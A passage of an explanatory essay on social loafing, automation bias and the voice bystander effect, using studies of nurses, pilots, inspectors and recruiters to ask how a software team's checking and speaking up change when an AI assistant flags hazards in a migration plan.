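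The experiment suggests that hiding the first checker's result from the second can preserve the second checker's effort, even without a promise of feedback. Seeing the result could reduce her effort in two ways. It shows her how good the first checker is, which lowers instrumentality if the work looks sound, and it gives her an answer to agree with, which takes less effort than working one out. The pair's advantage over a single checker matters just as much in practice, because it means a second check can be worth having even when the second checker puts in less effort. This is a more hopeful result than the one from the simulated plant.

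People also seem to check less carefully when they think the other checker is very reliable. In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, which Bertović describes, people looked for 12 errors in a transcript, either alone or as one of a series of checkers. They made more mistakes when they believed the other checker was highly reliable than when they worked alone or with a less reliable one. They loafed less when the experimenters could identify their contributions.

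Bertović expected to find the same thing among people who inspect metal parts for hidden defects. Her experiments used ultrasound images of copper canisters designed to hold spent nuclear fuel. Few people were qualified to inspect these canisters, so she recruited mostly trainees, along with some researchers and instructors.

Bertović's first experiment tested people who expected someone to check their work. The 29 participants searched 20 images for 37 marks that could indicate a defect, and measured each one. They did this twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would do the same task after them. The belief made no significant difference. On average, participants missed one mark each time and measured five or six wrongly. But with so few marks missed, there was little room to show a decline in detection. Bertović adds that participants may simply have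 approached the task the same way both times, and that many of them probably valued it as a chance to learn.

In Bertović's second experiment, 55 people checked a report that another inspector had supposedly written. It contained 13 errors: three missing marks, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. She told some of the checkers that this inspector had long experience, expecting them to trust the report more and miss more errors, but they did not. The errors seem to have been obvious enough to outweigh the inspector's reputation, since only five checkers rated his work above their own. As a group, the checkers found more of the marks than the report had listed and recorded fewer false alarms, though they made as many measuring errors.

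Bertović interprets this as social compensation, which fits the checkers' low opinion of their predecessor and their interest in the task. But her comparison doesn't establish it, because she compared the checkers with the faulty report rather than with people working alone, and anyone who checked such a report with ordinary care would have improved it. The experiment does suggest that people judge colleagues more by their work than by their credentials. It can't show what the checkers would do after a long run of correct reports, which is when the model predicts the least checking.

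Marold's (2011) experiment provides better evidence of compensation because it varied only what people believed about their partner. According to Bertović's account, people monitoring an automated system with an imaginary partner loafed when they knew nothing about the partner's attitude or heard that the partner was keen to do well. Those who heard that the partner might be slacking put in more effort.

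Compensation therefore offers some protection against a bad checker, but only if the others know he is bad. If a colleague is excellent at finding nine kinds of fault but useless at the tenth, everyone will think he is excellent and have no reason to compensate for him on the tenth. Inspectors' expectations may also be a problem, because an inspector who doubts he will find anything an earlier one missed has little reason to search hard. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66% of inspectors said they were unlikely to find a defect that an earlier inspector had missed.

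### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used paired checking for decades. Before giving certain drugs, a nurse must ask a second nurse to verify details such as the patient, drug and dose. Nurses generally describe the second check as a backup. One interviewee in *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* called it a safeguard for patients, because if one nurse makes an error, the other should be able to spot it.

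Whether the second nurse catches an error depends partly on how independent her check is. In an independent check, she works out the dose herself and compares it with her colleague's figure. In a "primed" check, the first nurse tells her the answer, or otherwise signals what to expect, and she confirms it. Cymek and Manzey's second checkers reduced their effort in an arrangement similar to the primed check.

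In the most informative field study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses nearly always made the second check when the rules required it, but they rarely did so independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put adherence above 90% and fully independent checks at only about 1%. Primed double checks, which are not independent, did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with checks by a single nurse. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

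When nurses double-checked a dose without a rule requiring it, errors were less likely and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's (2020) summary of the study. The collective effort model may explain this, because a nurse who chooses to ask for a second opinion presumably thinks it could change something. But the nurses chose which doses to double-check, and they may have done it more often on quiet shifts, when they would have made fewer errors anyway. Or they may have asked for help mainly with doses they found difficult, which would make double-checking look less effective than it was.

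Other research doesn't settle the question. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, only three of them good quality. One of those found fewer errors with double checks, another found no association, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Most of this literature therefore tests a rule requiring two nurses and provides little evidence about what two separate checks would achieve.

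One often-cited older study did find that staff made fewer errors with double-checking, 2.12 per thousand doses compared with 2.98 with single-checking, according to the background in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. That is a reduction of more than a quarter, but less than one error per thousand doses, and the researchers who found it doubted that it mattered clinically.

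Error counts can also mislead when they depend on what staff notice and report. *Medical error in neonatal units* reports a survey of 89 Italian units. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. They may have made more errors or been better at finding and recording them. Units with no double check didn't differ significantly from units that double-checked every drug. Westbrook and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having observers watch staff give the doses.

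*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that staff made while ordering or preparing a drug and that a double check could have caught before the drug was given. None of them were caught. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not recognise the mistake. In the other 15, the check apparently never reached that step. A rule that makes people check every item would address only those 15 cases.

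People can leave out most of a double check even in an exercise about safety. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants identified or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards but performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check. The most common item was checking the dose, which 48% of participants did.

Social loafing is only one possible reason these checks add so little. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses were less likely to follow double-checking rules when they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded medication rooms or had no second nurse available. They also note that responsibility may diffuse between the two checkers, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. A junior nurse could check thoroughly and still stay silent for that last reason.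 The hospital studies show little benefit from double checks as nurses usually perform them. Unlike the Berlin experiments, however, they did not measure how hard the second checker tried, so they cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from loafing.

### Blinding and individual feedback as remedies

If primed checks are the weak point, having people check separately should help, and a recent experiment supports this. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to find trains that were on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People also did better when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine several. The billing program in the migration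 example is the harder kind of problem, because nothing in the plan looks wrong and an engineer has to connect the plan with something she knows from elsewhere.

Two checks are difficult to keep independent outside a laboratory. German nuclear safety standards require the plant owner and an authorised inspector to perform and evaluate certain manual ultrasonic tests independently. Bertović points out that the two inspectors often know each other and are both likely to know the results of the previous inspection. In other industries, practitioners told her, a second inspection is rare and a supervisor usually just checks the report sheet, so the second person to sign may never have looked at the metal.

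The migration team could easily blind its checks by having each engineer read the plan alone and send the lead a list of concerns before seeing anyone else's. The lists would also show the lead what each person had contributed, which is part of what individual feedback requires. Reviewing one document would still take four people's time, and Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving mandatory independent checks for higher-risk situations for much the same reason. If every small change needed four separate reviews, the engineers would soon find ways to avoid them, as nurses do when they skip a check that seems unnecessary.

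Individual feedback also has drawbacks. Bertović describes a study in which highly experienced inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally have inspected in far less time, because they feared their superiors would judge them on the results. When the researchers assured them that the results were anonymous, they returned to working roughly as they did on the job. Fear of evaluation had made them put in more effort, but no employer could sustain that pace.

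Feedback is also harder to give in a real project than in an experiment. The Berlin researchers knew how many failures their simulated system had, so they could tell each participant how many she had found. The migration lead doesn't know how many hazards are in the plan. She can count each engineer's comments but not the problems he missed, and an engineer who expects her to judge him by his comments can satisfy her with trivial ones.

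## Checking less carefully when a machine has checked first

The Berlin laboratory that studied pairs of human checkers also replaced the first checker with a robot. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had students search for defects on circuit boards that a robot had supposedly inspected already. Much like the engineers on the migration team, the students saw what the machine had marked and had to find the rest. Related experiments tested students and pilots in simulated cockpits and recruiters reviewing job applications. In all these experiments, the machines displayed marks, alerts or recommendations but couldn't hold a conversation.

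### A robot that missed five defects

The 42 students each searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images came in four blocks of 80, each with 24 defects. A program blurred every image except a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long.

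About half the students worked alone. The others worked with Panda, an industrial robot arm that they had watched passing a webcam over trays of boards. Their boards arrived with red marks around the defects Panda had supposedly found, and the researchers asked them to add any missing marks and remove any wrong ones. In fact, the researchers had made the marks themselves, covering all 72 defects in the first three blocks but only 19 of the 24 in the last.

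Of the five unmarked defects, students working alone found 4.2 on average, while those working with the robot Panda found 3.3. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in anything else they measured. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board and sped up from around 19 seconds per image to 11 by the end. Both also said afterwards that they had tried hard, done well and felt responsible for the task.

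The researchers' explanation is that Panda's partners kept moving the square across the board but thought less about what appeared in it. They compare this with two earlier findings. In a 2012 experiment by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, people working with an automated assistant opened the readings that would have exposed its error, missed the error, and didn't know afterwards what the readings had been. In a 2007 study of airline pilots, most looked at the display of the current flight mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for what the aircraft was doing.

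The students therefore seem to have looked but failed to notice, and a record of their activity would not have exposed the problem. Even if the migration lead could see that the newcomer had opened every page of the plan and spent forty minutes on it, she couldn't tell whether the newcomer had thought about what the plan left out.

Panda's partners may also have missed more because unmarked defects were rare. Students working alone came across a defect on about one image in four, while Panda's partners spent about an hour searching 240 images that had no unmarked defects. People struggle to keep expecting something that never turns up, even when they feel fully responsible for finding it. A good AI hazard-spotter would also leave few hazards for people to find. If rarity is the cause, reminding the engineers of their responsibilities won't help much.

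The statistical evidence for the difference in detection is also weak. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic gives about .07, above the usual threshold of .05. The students had signed up for one of two studies, only one of which mentioned robots in its title, so the groups may have differed from the start. Nobody in the experiment had a human partner, so it can't show whether people check less carefully after a robot than after a colleague.

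The paper also describes an earlier experiment that did include human partners, in which Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with coloured cotton balls alone, with another person or with a robot. People filled as many bags, with as few errors, in every condition, but those with a robot partner reported the least effort. This experiment suggests a loss of effort from what people reported, and the other suggests it from what they found. *Idle Minds*, which describes a further series of experiments on human-AI teams, also found that the effect on social loafing varied. Cymek told Robohub that measuring the size of the problem would take tests in real workplaces, with skilled workers who routinely share their work with robots.

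### Acting on an alarm and relaxing in its silence

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing while it is silent. The migration team is complying when it makes a new backup because the assistant has warned that the last one is nine days old. It is relying on the assistant when it assumes that the rest of the plan is sound because the assistant raised nothing else.

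People form these habits from different experiences. They have reason to doubt an assistant's warnings after false alarms, and its silence after it has missed a hazard. A team that is tired of trivial warnings may start ignoring them and still assume there is no hazard when the assistant is silent.

Too much compliance can do serious harm. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. But a radiologist can examine and dispute a wrong recommendation. The danger for the engineers is reliance, because no one has mentioned the billing program and they have no claim about it to dispute.

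Some reliance on the assistant is sensible, and the better the assistant, the more reliance is justified. Suppose that a share p of all plans contain a serious hazard, and that the assistant flags a share c of those hazards and never gives a false alarm. If it flags nothing in a plan, the chance that the plan contains a hazard is p(1 − c)/(1 − pc). If three plans in ten contain a hazard, that chance is 18% when the assistant catches half of the hazards, 8% when it catches 80%, and 2% when it catches 95%. An engineer with the best of these assistants would have to read about 48 unflagged plans, on average, to find one with a hazard. She has good reason to read them faster than she used to, and is complacent only if she checks less than these odds justify.

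The odds depend on c, which the engineers have to estimate from experience that can mislead them. Panda's partners had seen it mark 72 defects out of 72. If every defect had been equally hard for the robot, that record would have been strong evidence that it missed no more than about 4%. It then missed five of the next 24, or 21%. The researchers had arranged these misses, but an assistant's record can also be a poor guide when the work changes. Twenty successful warnings about backups and column lengths are weak evidence that it will catch a conflict with another team's software.

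An assistant's record may also look better than it is. The team will learn of a false alarm when someone investigates it, but will learn of a missed hazard only if somebody else spots it or it causes damage. When people check less, they find fewer of the assistant's misses, so its known record improves and they have more reason to check less. This can continue until a missed hazard causes damage that nobody can overlook.

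A clean record has a similar effect when the first checker is human. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which second checkers who saw that the first person was making almost no errors checked less and less as the session went on. They also missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

### What people miss when an aid stays silent

During the 1990s, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, ran a series of experiments on what they called automation bias. They divided the resulting errors into omission errors and commission errors. An omission error comes from too much reliance on an automated aid, when someone fails to notice a problem because the aid has not flagged it. A commission error comes from too much compliance, when someone follows an aid's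 instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

In the first experiment in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students operated a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or one of four gauges moved into the red. There were 100 of these events over eight trials, each lasting just over eight minutes.

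Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it didn't announce, while students who had never had one missed 0.18 (3%). The events were identical and appeared on the same screen, so the aid must have made the difference. Students with the aid also made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of six, following its wrong instructions even though a glance at the gauge or map would have revealed the mistake. The aid still helped on a simple count of correct responses, which rose from 83.7 to 88.7 out of 100.

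These students had little blind faith in the aid. Afterwards they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had actually announced 94%. Although they thought it missed nearly one event in five, they still failed to look for the events it missed. Waiting for the next announcement had probably replaced their habit of scanning the gauges, and they could wait without first deciding that the aid was trustworthy.

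Skitka also asked the students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors, with a correlation of 0.44. This is one of the few measurements that link actual misses to the diffusion of responsibility onto an automated aid. But the students answered after the flights, so those who had made little effort to watch the gauges may just have been describing what they had done. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid had failed tended to make fewer errors, but the same doubt applies, because only students who were watching the gauges could notice what the aid had missed.

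In Skitka's next experiment, students flying in pairs did no better at catching unannounced events than students flying alone. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, all with the aid. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people had each missed 31% independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time.

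The multiplication problems may explain part of this, since a co-pilot doing sums can't watch a gauge. The pilots may also have watched less because they had a co-pilot, as the paired students in the Berlin control room did. A co-pilot who noticed an event had to tell the pilot because she couldn't respond to it herself, and the results don't distinguish co-pilots who noticed nothing from those who noticed and kept quiet. Whatever the reason, adding a second person who relied on the same aid gave no measurable protection against its misses. The four engineers on the migration team also all rely on the same assistant.

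Skitka also tested some remedies in the second experiment. She told a third of the crews that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another third that they must. She told the rest that people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids, and explained how to avoid these errors. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction. Neither the order to check nor the prompt made a significant difference. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but omission errors didn't change.

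Omission errors might be harder to train away because no message appears on the screen to prompt a check. A commission error begins with a message, which can remind a person of what she learned about false instructions, but a designer can't put the word "Verify" beside an alert that never appears. For the same reason, adding "AI can make mistakes" to the bottom of every assistant warning would do little for the billing program.

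### Making people answer for what they miss

Paired workers in Berlin checked as much as solo workers when they expected feedback on their individual performance. A company could protect itself fairly easily if being answerable for one's work has the same effect when the partner is a machine, but the evidence on that is mixed.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulated cockpit with computer displays. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experimenters had held them accountable, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

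Accountability may work only when people accept it as their own. Or careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, without the feeling causing the checking. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment and didn't assign pilots to feel one way or the other, so it can't show which explanation is right. Professional pilots may also already expect to answer for their mistakes, in which case a demand from an experimenter would have added little for them and more for the students in Berlin.

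*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a clearer benefit from accountability. In this experiment, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters had made accountable. But the study mainly concerned people who follow a faulty aid, and Skitka's training experiment suggests that a remedy for following bad instructions won't necessarily help people notice what an aid has left out.

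A general statement that everyone remains responsible for the plan is probably the weakest way to hold the migration team accountable. It resembles the demand that made no difference to the pilots. The Berlin participants who kept checking were expecting feedback about their own results on the task at hand, which is more specific and harder to ignore.

### Less effort with a better machine

People rely more on better machines, so a better machine could in principle lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua worked out when this would happen and then tested the idea on professional recruiters.

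In his model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. A machine gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and a number a describes how informative the scores are. Good candidates receive scores with density a·s^(a−1), so high scores are common among them, and bad candidates receive scores with density a(1 − s)^(a−1). When a is 1 the scores are pure noise, and as a increases they approach certainty. If a share p of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a candidate with score s is good:

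P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can then either study the application, which takes effort C and always reveals the truth, or go along with the machine. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. Going along gives her a correct decision with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger, so she studies the application only when P lies between C and 1 − C, and not when the machine leaves her nearly certain.

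A more accurate machine can make the recruiter's decisions slightly worse. This happens, for example, when half the candidates are good and the effort of studying an application equals a tenth of the value of a correct decision. If a is 2, the machine alone would be right 75% of the time. The recruiter goes along with it on 20% of applications and studies the others, and 99% of her decisions are correct. If a is 3, the machine alone would be right 87.5% of the time, but she goes along with it on 59% of applications, and 98.4% of her decisions are correct.

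The recruiter in this example is acting sensibly. With the better machine she makes a few more mistakes but halves her effort, and by her own reckoning she is better off. Her employer is worse off only if it cares more about mistakes than she does, or if she does nothing useful with the time she saves. The example also assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. Dell'Acqua assumed this to keep the mathematics simple, and points out that if human judgment is imperfect, a better machine would bring larger gains overall, though decisions could still get worse over part of the range.

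For the experiment, he hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience. Each read 44 applications for a software job and chose which candidates to interview based on their mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how each person had scored in mathematics. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an algorithm that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an algorithm knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20.

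Recruiters with the 85% algorithm followed its recommendations more often than those with the 75% algorithm, and spent less time on each application. They were also slightly less accurate. The blogger Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right decision about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker algorithm and 74% with the better one. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

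Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One group read that the algorithm had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", and the other read "well" and "some mistakes". Any of these phrases could have produced the effect. He is more confident about the difference in time and effort, which is the part of the study most relevant to complacency.

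Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent more time on each application than recruiters with no AI. Part of the difference in effort between the two algorithm groups may therefore come from recruiters working harder because they distrusted the weaker algorithm, rather than from others working less with the stronger one. Participants in Marold's experiment similarly worked harder when they heard that their partner might be slacking.

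It is also unclear whether more attention would have helped the recruiters. The 85% algorithm was far more accurate on its own than the recruiters who were supposed to correct it, and they made the results less accurate by overruling it. More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker algorithm but worse with the 85% algorithm and the perfect one, apparently because they overruled the algorithm more often. A person's attention helps only if she can see something the machine can't. The recruiters apparently saw little of that kind in the résumés, but the newcomer on the migration team knows about a program that isn't mentioned in the assistant's files.

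The experiment also didn't test what happens when the algorithm says nothing. The algorithm gave a recommendation on every application, which reminded the recruiter each time that there was a decision to make. An assistant that posts only when it finds a hazard gives no reminder the rest of the time.

### Two takeoffs without flaps

Airliners need their flaps and slats, the movable panels at the back and front of the wing, to take off safely at normal speeds. Pilots set them before takeoff and confirm the setting with a checklist. As a backup, a cockpit warning sounds if the pilots apply takeoff power with the flaps or slats set incorrectly. In two well-known accidents involving McDonnell Douglas MD-82s, the pilots forgot to set the flaps and the warning did not sound.

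Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after takeoff from Detroit on 16 August 1987, killing 156 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its accident report, *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988), that the crew did not go through the taxi checklist and so never checked the flaps and slats. The aircraft climbed about 45 feet in the 14 seconds before it hit an obstacle. The NTSB calculated that it would have cleared the obstacle by 600 feet if the flaps and slats had been set correctly.

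The flaps had been on two checklists until eight months before the accident. Pilots used to set them in two stages, and the before-takeoff checklist reminded them to make the final setting. In May 1985 the airline told its pilots to choose the takeoff setting as soon as they began to taxi, and added the flaps to the taxi checklist. It kept the flaps on the before-takeoff checklist to ease the transition, then removed them in December 1986. After that, a crew that skipped the taxi checklist had no other written reminder to set the flaps, only the warning system.

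The warning system had no electrical power. Investigators traced the loss to a circuit breaker but found nothing wrong with the breaker itself, according to NTSB records. Other warnings in the same system still worked, including the stall warnings, which the cockpit recorder captured after takeoff. A pilot who had travelled in the cockpit that morning reported hearing the system call out "flaps, flaps" as the aircraft taxied in at Saginaw, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989). The airline's training manager told investigators that if the system failed, "we would expect to somehow be annunciated", but said the airline did not train pilots on this point.

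Spanair Flight 5022 crashed on leaving Madrid on 20 August 2008, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. According to Lacagnina (2012), who summarises the official Spanish report, the crew had already taxied out once, returned to the ramp because of an excessively high temperature reading, and set off again after an hour's delay. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives quotes the investigators' findings that the pilots didn't move the flap lever, didn't check the lever or its indicator lights during the checklist after engine start, and left out the flaps during the taxi checklist. They did a final visual check just before takeoff, but it "was not a real check" of what the instruments showed.

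The investigators never reliably established why the Spanair warning system failed. The Aviation Safety Network lists the system's failure as a contributing factor, along with poor coordination between the pilots when interruptions broke up their preparations.

Neither accident is good evidence that people check less because they have a warning system. In the Northwest case, the probable cause was the crew's failure to perform the checklist, and the power failure was a contributing factor. In the Spanair case, investigators found interruptions and omitted steps. Pilots who lose their place in a checklist haven't decided to rely on an alarm to catch unset flaps. Manufacturers installed these alarms because crews were already forgetting to set the flaps.

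The accidents are better evidence about how crews respond when an alarm stays silent. A takeoff alarm is silent when the flaps are set correctly, but also when they are retracted and the alarm has failed. The pilots could have told the difference only by testing the alarm or looking at the flaps. Crews sometimes skip the test as well. The Spanish investigating commission CIAIAC found that the pilots of a 2007 flight from Lanzarote to Barcelona had not tested the takeoff warning system, although the cockpit checklist required it. They had also overlooked an open circuit breaker, and they began to taxi without setting the flaps.

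The migration team's assistant, Claude Tag, could fail in a similar way, because it posts no notice when it stops reading an inactive channel. Engineers who expect to be alerted to a failure would be making the same assumption as the training manager. They could test the assistant by mentioning it and asking what it has read.

### Lost attention, saved time and lost skill

People who check less after a machine has checked may be paying less attention or using the time for something more useful, or they may have become worse at checking. If engineers comment less on one another's code after their company adds an AI reviewer, any of these could explain it. A simpler explanation would be that the AI had already made the obvious comments.

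Reduced attention is the best explanation of the circuit-board result, if the result holds up. The students saved no time they could have used elsewhere, and 90 minutes is too short to lose the ability to see a scratch. Skitka's students were steering the whole time, so they could have used any attention they saved for that. But those with the aid steered no better than those without it and found the work just as difficult. The aid seems to have made them watch less, with no benefit except its announcements.

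The recruiters' reduced effort comes closer to a sensible saving of time. Those with the better algorithm had a real reason to spend less time on each application, and in a normal job they could have used that time to interview candidates. The experiment gave them nothing else to do, so it could measure the harm from reduced effort but not any benefit. A manager can distinguish saved time from lost attention only by looking at what people do with the time. If the assistant's check of the backups frees the newcomer to ask her former colleagues in billing what runs at night, she will find the worst hazard in the plan even though she checks less of it.

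People take longer to lose a skill than any of these experiments lasted. Dell'Acqua cites Matthew Beane's 2019 study of training in robotic surgery to support the view that people who delegate too much can lose skills. The most direct way to distinguish lost skill from drifting attention is to take the machine away. Once people know they are on their own, they should return to their old standard if their attention had drifted, but not if they have lost the skill. Skitka compared students who had the aid with students who never had it and didn't withdraw it from anyone, so her results can't show how quickly people would recover.

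The distinction affects what a team should do when its assistant is temporarily unavailable. If the engineers can review a migration plan themselves but have been relying on the assistant, a clear announcement that it is down may be enough to get them to read the plan properly. If they joined the company after the assistant was introduced and have never reviewed a migration without it, they will know from the announcement that the review is their job, but they will still need to learn how to do it.

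## Staying silent about a problem one has noticed

Suppose the newcomer on the migration team has read the plan carefully and noticed that it leaves out the nightly billing run. If she gives no warning, careless reading and lost skill can't be the reason. She still has to decide that the gap is serious, feel that the warning is hers to give, and post it. The best evidence on these steps comes from employees and students who were working only with other people. Newer experiments have put a chatbot into a group, but nearly all measured how people talked, not whether they warned anyone about a problem.

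### Open secrets at work

Managers are often unaware of problems that everyone below them knows about. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, proposed that this shared knowledge is part of the cause. The more certain an employee is that her colleagues also know about a problem, the less she feels personally responsible for telling the manager. Speaking up takes time and effort and may annoy somebody. If four colleagues know what she knows, she can hope that one of them will speak up instead.

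The researchers tested this in three studies. The first surveyed 132 employees and 25 managers who worked in teams at a Fortune 500 electronics company, and found that employees were less willing to speak up about issues they believed their colleagues also knew about. The survey can't show why, because an issue that everyone knows about may be an old one that the manager has already declined to fix. The other two studies were experiments, one in a laboratory with 163 business undergraduates working in a hierarchy, and one online with 440 American workers who responded to a scenario. In both, people felt less responsible for passing on information that others also had, and were less inclined to do so. The students had no careers at stake and the online workers were only imagining a workplace, but the survey has neither weakness. The agreement between such different designs is the main reason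 to believe the result.

This research is closer to the migration team's situation than the classic bystander studies are, because it concerns colleagues and work problems instead of strangers and seizures. Hussain and colleagues found that people held back more when their peers had good relationships with the manager and so could easily raise the matter themselves. An AI assistant can raise a problem about as easily as anyone could, because the lead has asked for its warnings and reads them in the team's channel, and it never needs to wait for a good moment. If the finding extends to machines, which nobody has tested, people would leave it to the assistant to speak up.

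Improving psychological safety, which managers often try when they hear too few warnings, probably wouldn't cure this problem. *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a summary from Maryland Smith, the business school where two of the researchers worked, reports that the results of all three studies held after statistical controls for whether people felt safe speaking and whether they thought it would make a difference. Among people who felt equally safe and equally hopeful, those who thought their colleagues already knew still spoke up less. The controls rely on questionnaires, which may not have captured all of people's fear, so some of it may remain in the result. But a safe climate makes posting a message less risky socially without changing the belief that somebody else is about to post it. An engineer can be comfortable with the lead and still think her message would be redundant.

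Some of the things managers do to build a good climate could make matters worse. According to the Institute for PR's summary of the research, sharing information widely and building strong relationships with staff can both strengthen the effect. The institute suggests stressing what is unique in each employee's contribution. This would help in the migration example, because only the newcomer knows about the billing run. Hussain and colleagues' account predicts that she will feel more responsible for it than for anything else in the plan, provided she realises that the others don't know about it. But she may overestimate how much they or the assistant know.

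### "It will say it" and "it must be fine"

Someone who notices a problem while working with an AI hazard-spotter might stay quiet because they expect the AI to report it, or because they take the AI's silence to mean that nothing is wrong. No experiment has separated these two reasons, and the case for taking both seriously is inferred from evidence on people and alarms.

Someone who thinks "it will say it" believes that the problem is real and that the assistant will raise it. She stops at the fourth step of the chain because she doesn't feel that the warning is her job. The office worker who spoke of a "bystander effect" to Qadri and colleagues described much the same thing. In the study *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people reacted to imagined uses of AI in remote teams. One participant worried that people who let an AI raise whatever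 they find uncomfortable might "unintentionally train" themselves not to ask questions in any other way. Another thought that people in small teams would be more likely to step in and less likely to assume that somebody else would. Both were giving opinions about situations they had not been in.

Someone may notice a gap and worry about it, then decide "it must be fine" because the assistant hasn't mentioned it. How much that should reassure her depends on what the assistant can see. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the billing run is a real problem, and believes the assistant would flag four out of five such problems. If it posts its warnings and the billing run isn't among them, she should lower her estimate to about 17% (0.5 × 0.2, divided by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), and she might then decide not to bother the lead. She has reasoned correctly, but from a false belief about the assistant.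 It has no access to the billing system, so it would have flagged nothing in either case, and her estimate should have stayed at 50%.

In a group chat, the thought "it must be fine" may do more damage than "it will say it." Darley and Latané's students couldn't find out whether anyone else had gone for help, so each could hope that someone had. In a channel, everyone can see whether the assistant has posted. An assistant asked to review a plan will usually finish within minutes. Once its list appears without the billing run, the newcomer has little reason to expect it to raise the matter later, but may be tempted to think "it must be fine" from then until Saturday night. The exception is an assistant that monitors continuously, because it might always post something later and people could keep waiting for it.

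People may also read more into an AI assistant's silence than into a colleague's. When a colleague says nothing about the billing run, the newcomer can suppose that he is busy, shy, or reluctant to contradict the lead. Few of these explanations apply to an AI assistant, so she has more reason to take its silence as a sign that it found no problem.

The newcomer could instead read the same silence as a sign that the assistant doesn't know. Then she would be the only member of the team with the information, and the research on open secrets suggests that she would feel more obliged to speak. She might feel this even more strongly if she expects the extra blame that a human with an AI teammate received in Nyilasy and colleagues' scenarios. The AI's visible silence could therefore prompt a warning or suppress one, probably depending on whether she believes the assistant has looked at the billing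 system and found nothing wrong or has never looked at it.

### When one warning prompts another

Both arguments assume that an active hazard-spotter makes other people quieter. Research on coworkers suggests the opposite. In *You Speak, I Speak*, Ng, Lucianetti and colleagues looked for voice contagion, in which seeing a coworker make a suggestion leads an employee to make suggestions too. They found it in two experiments, one in which 661 employed people read a short description of a workplace and one in which 548 people recalled an experience of their own, and in a field study of 549 people.

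Ng and colleagues trace the contagion of speaking up to two beliefs. A person who watches a coworker speak up becomes more confident that she could do it effectively herself, and more convinced that speaking up gets results and that the organisation values it. The contagion did not depend on how warm or competent people thought the coworker was, and they take this to mean that any coworker can start it.

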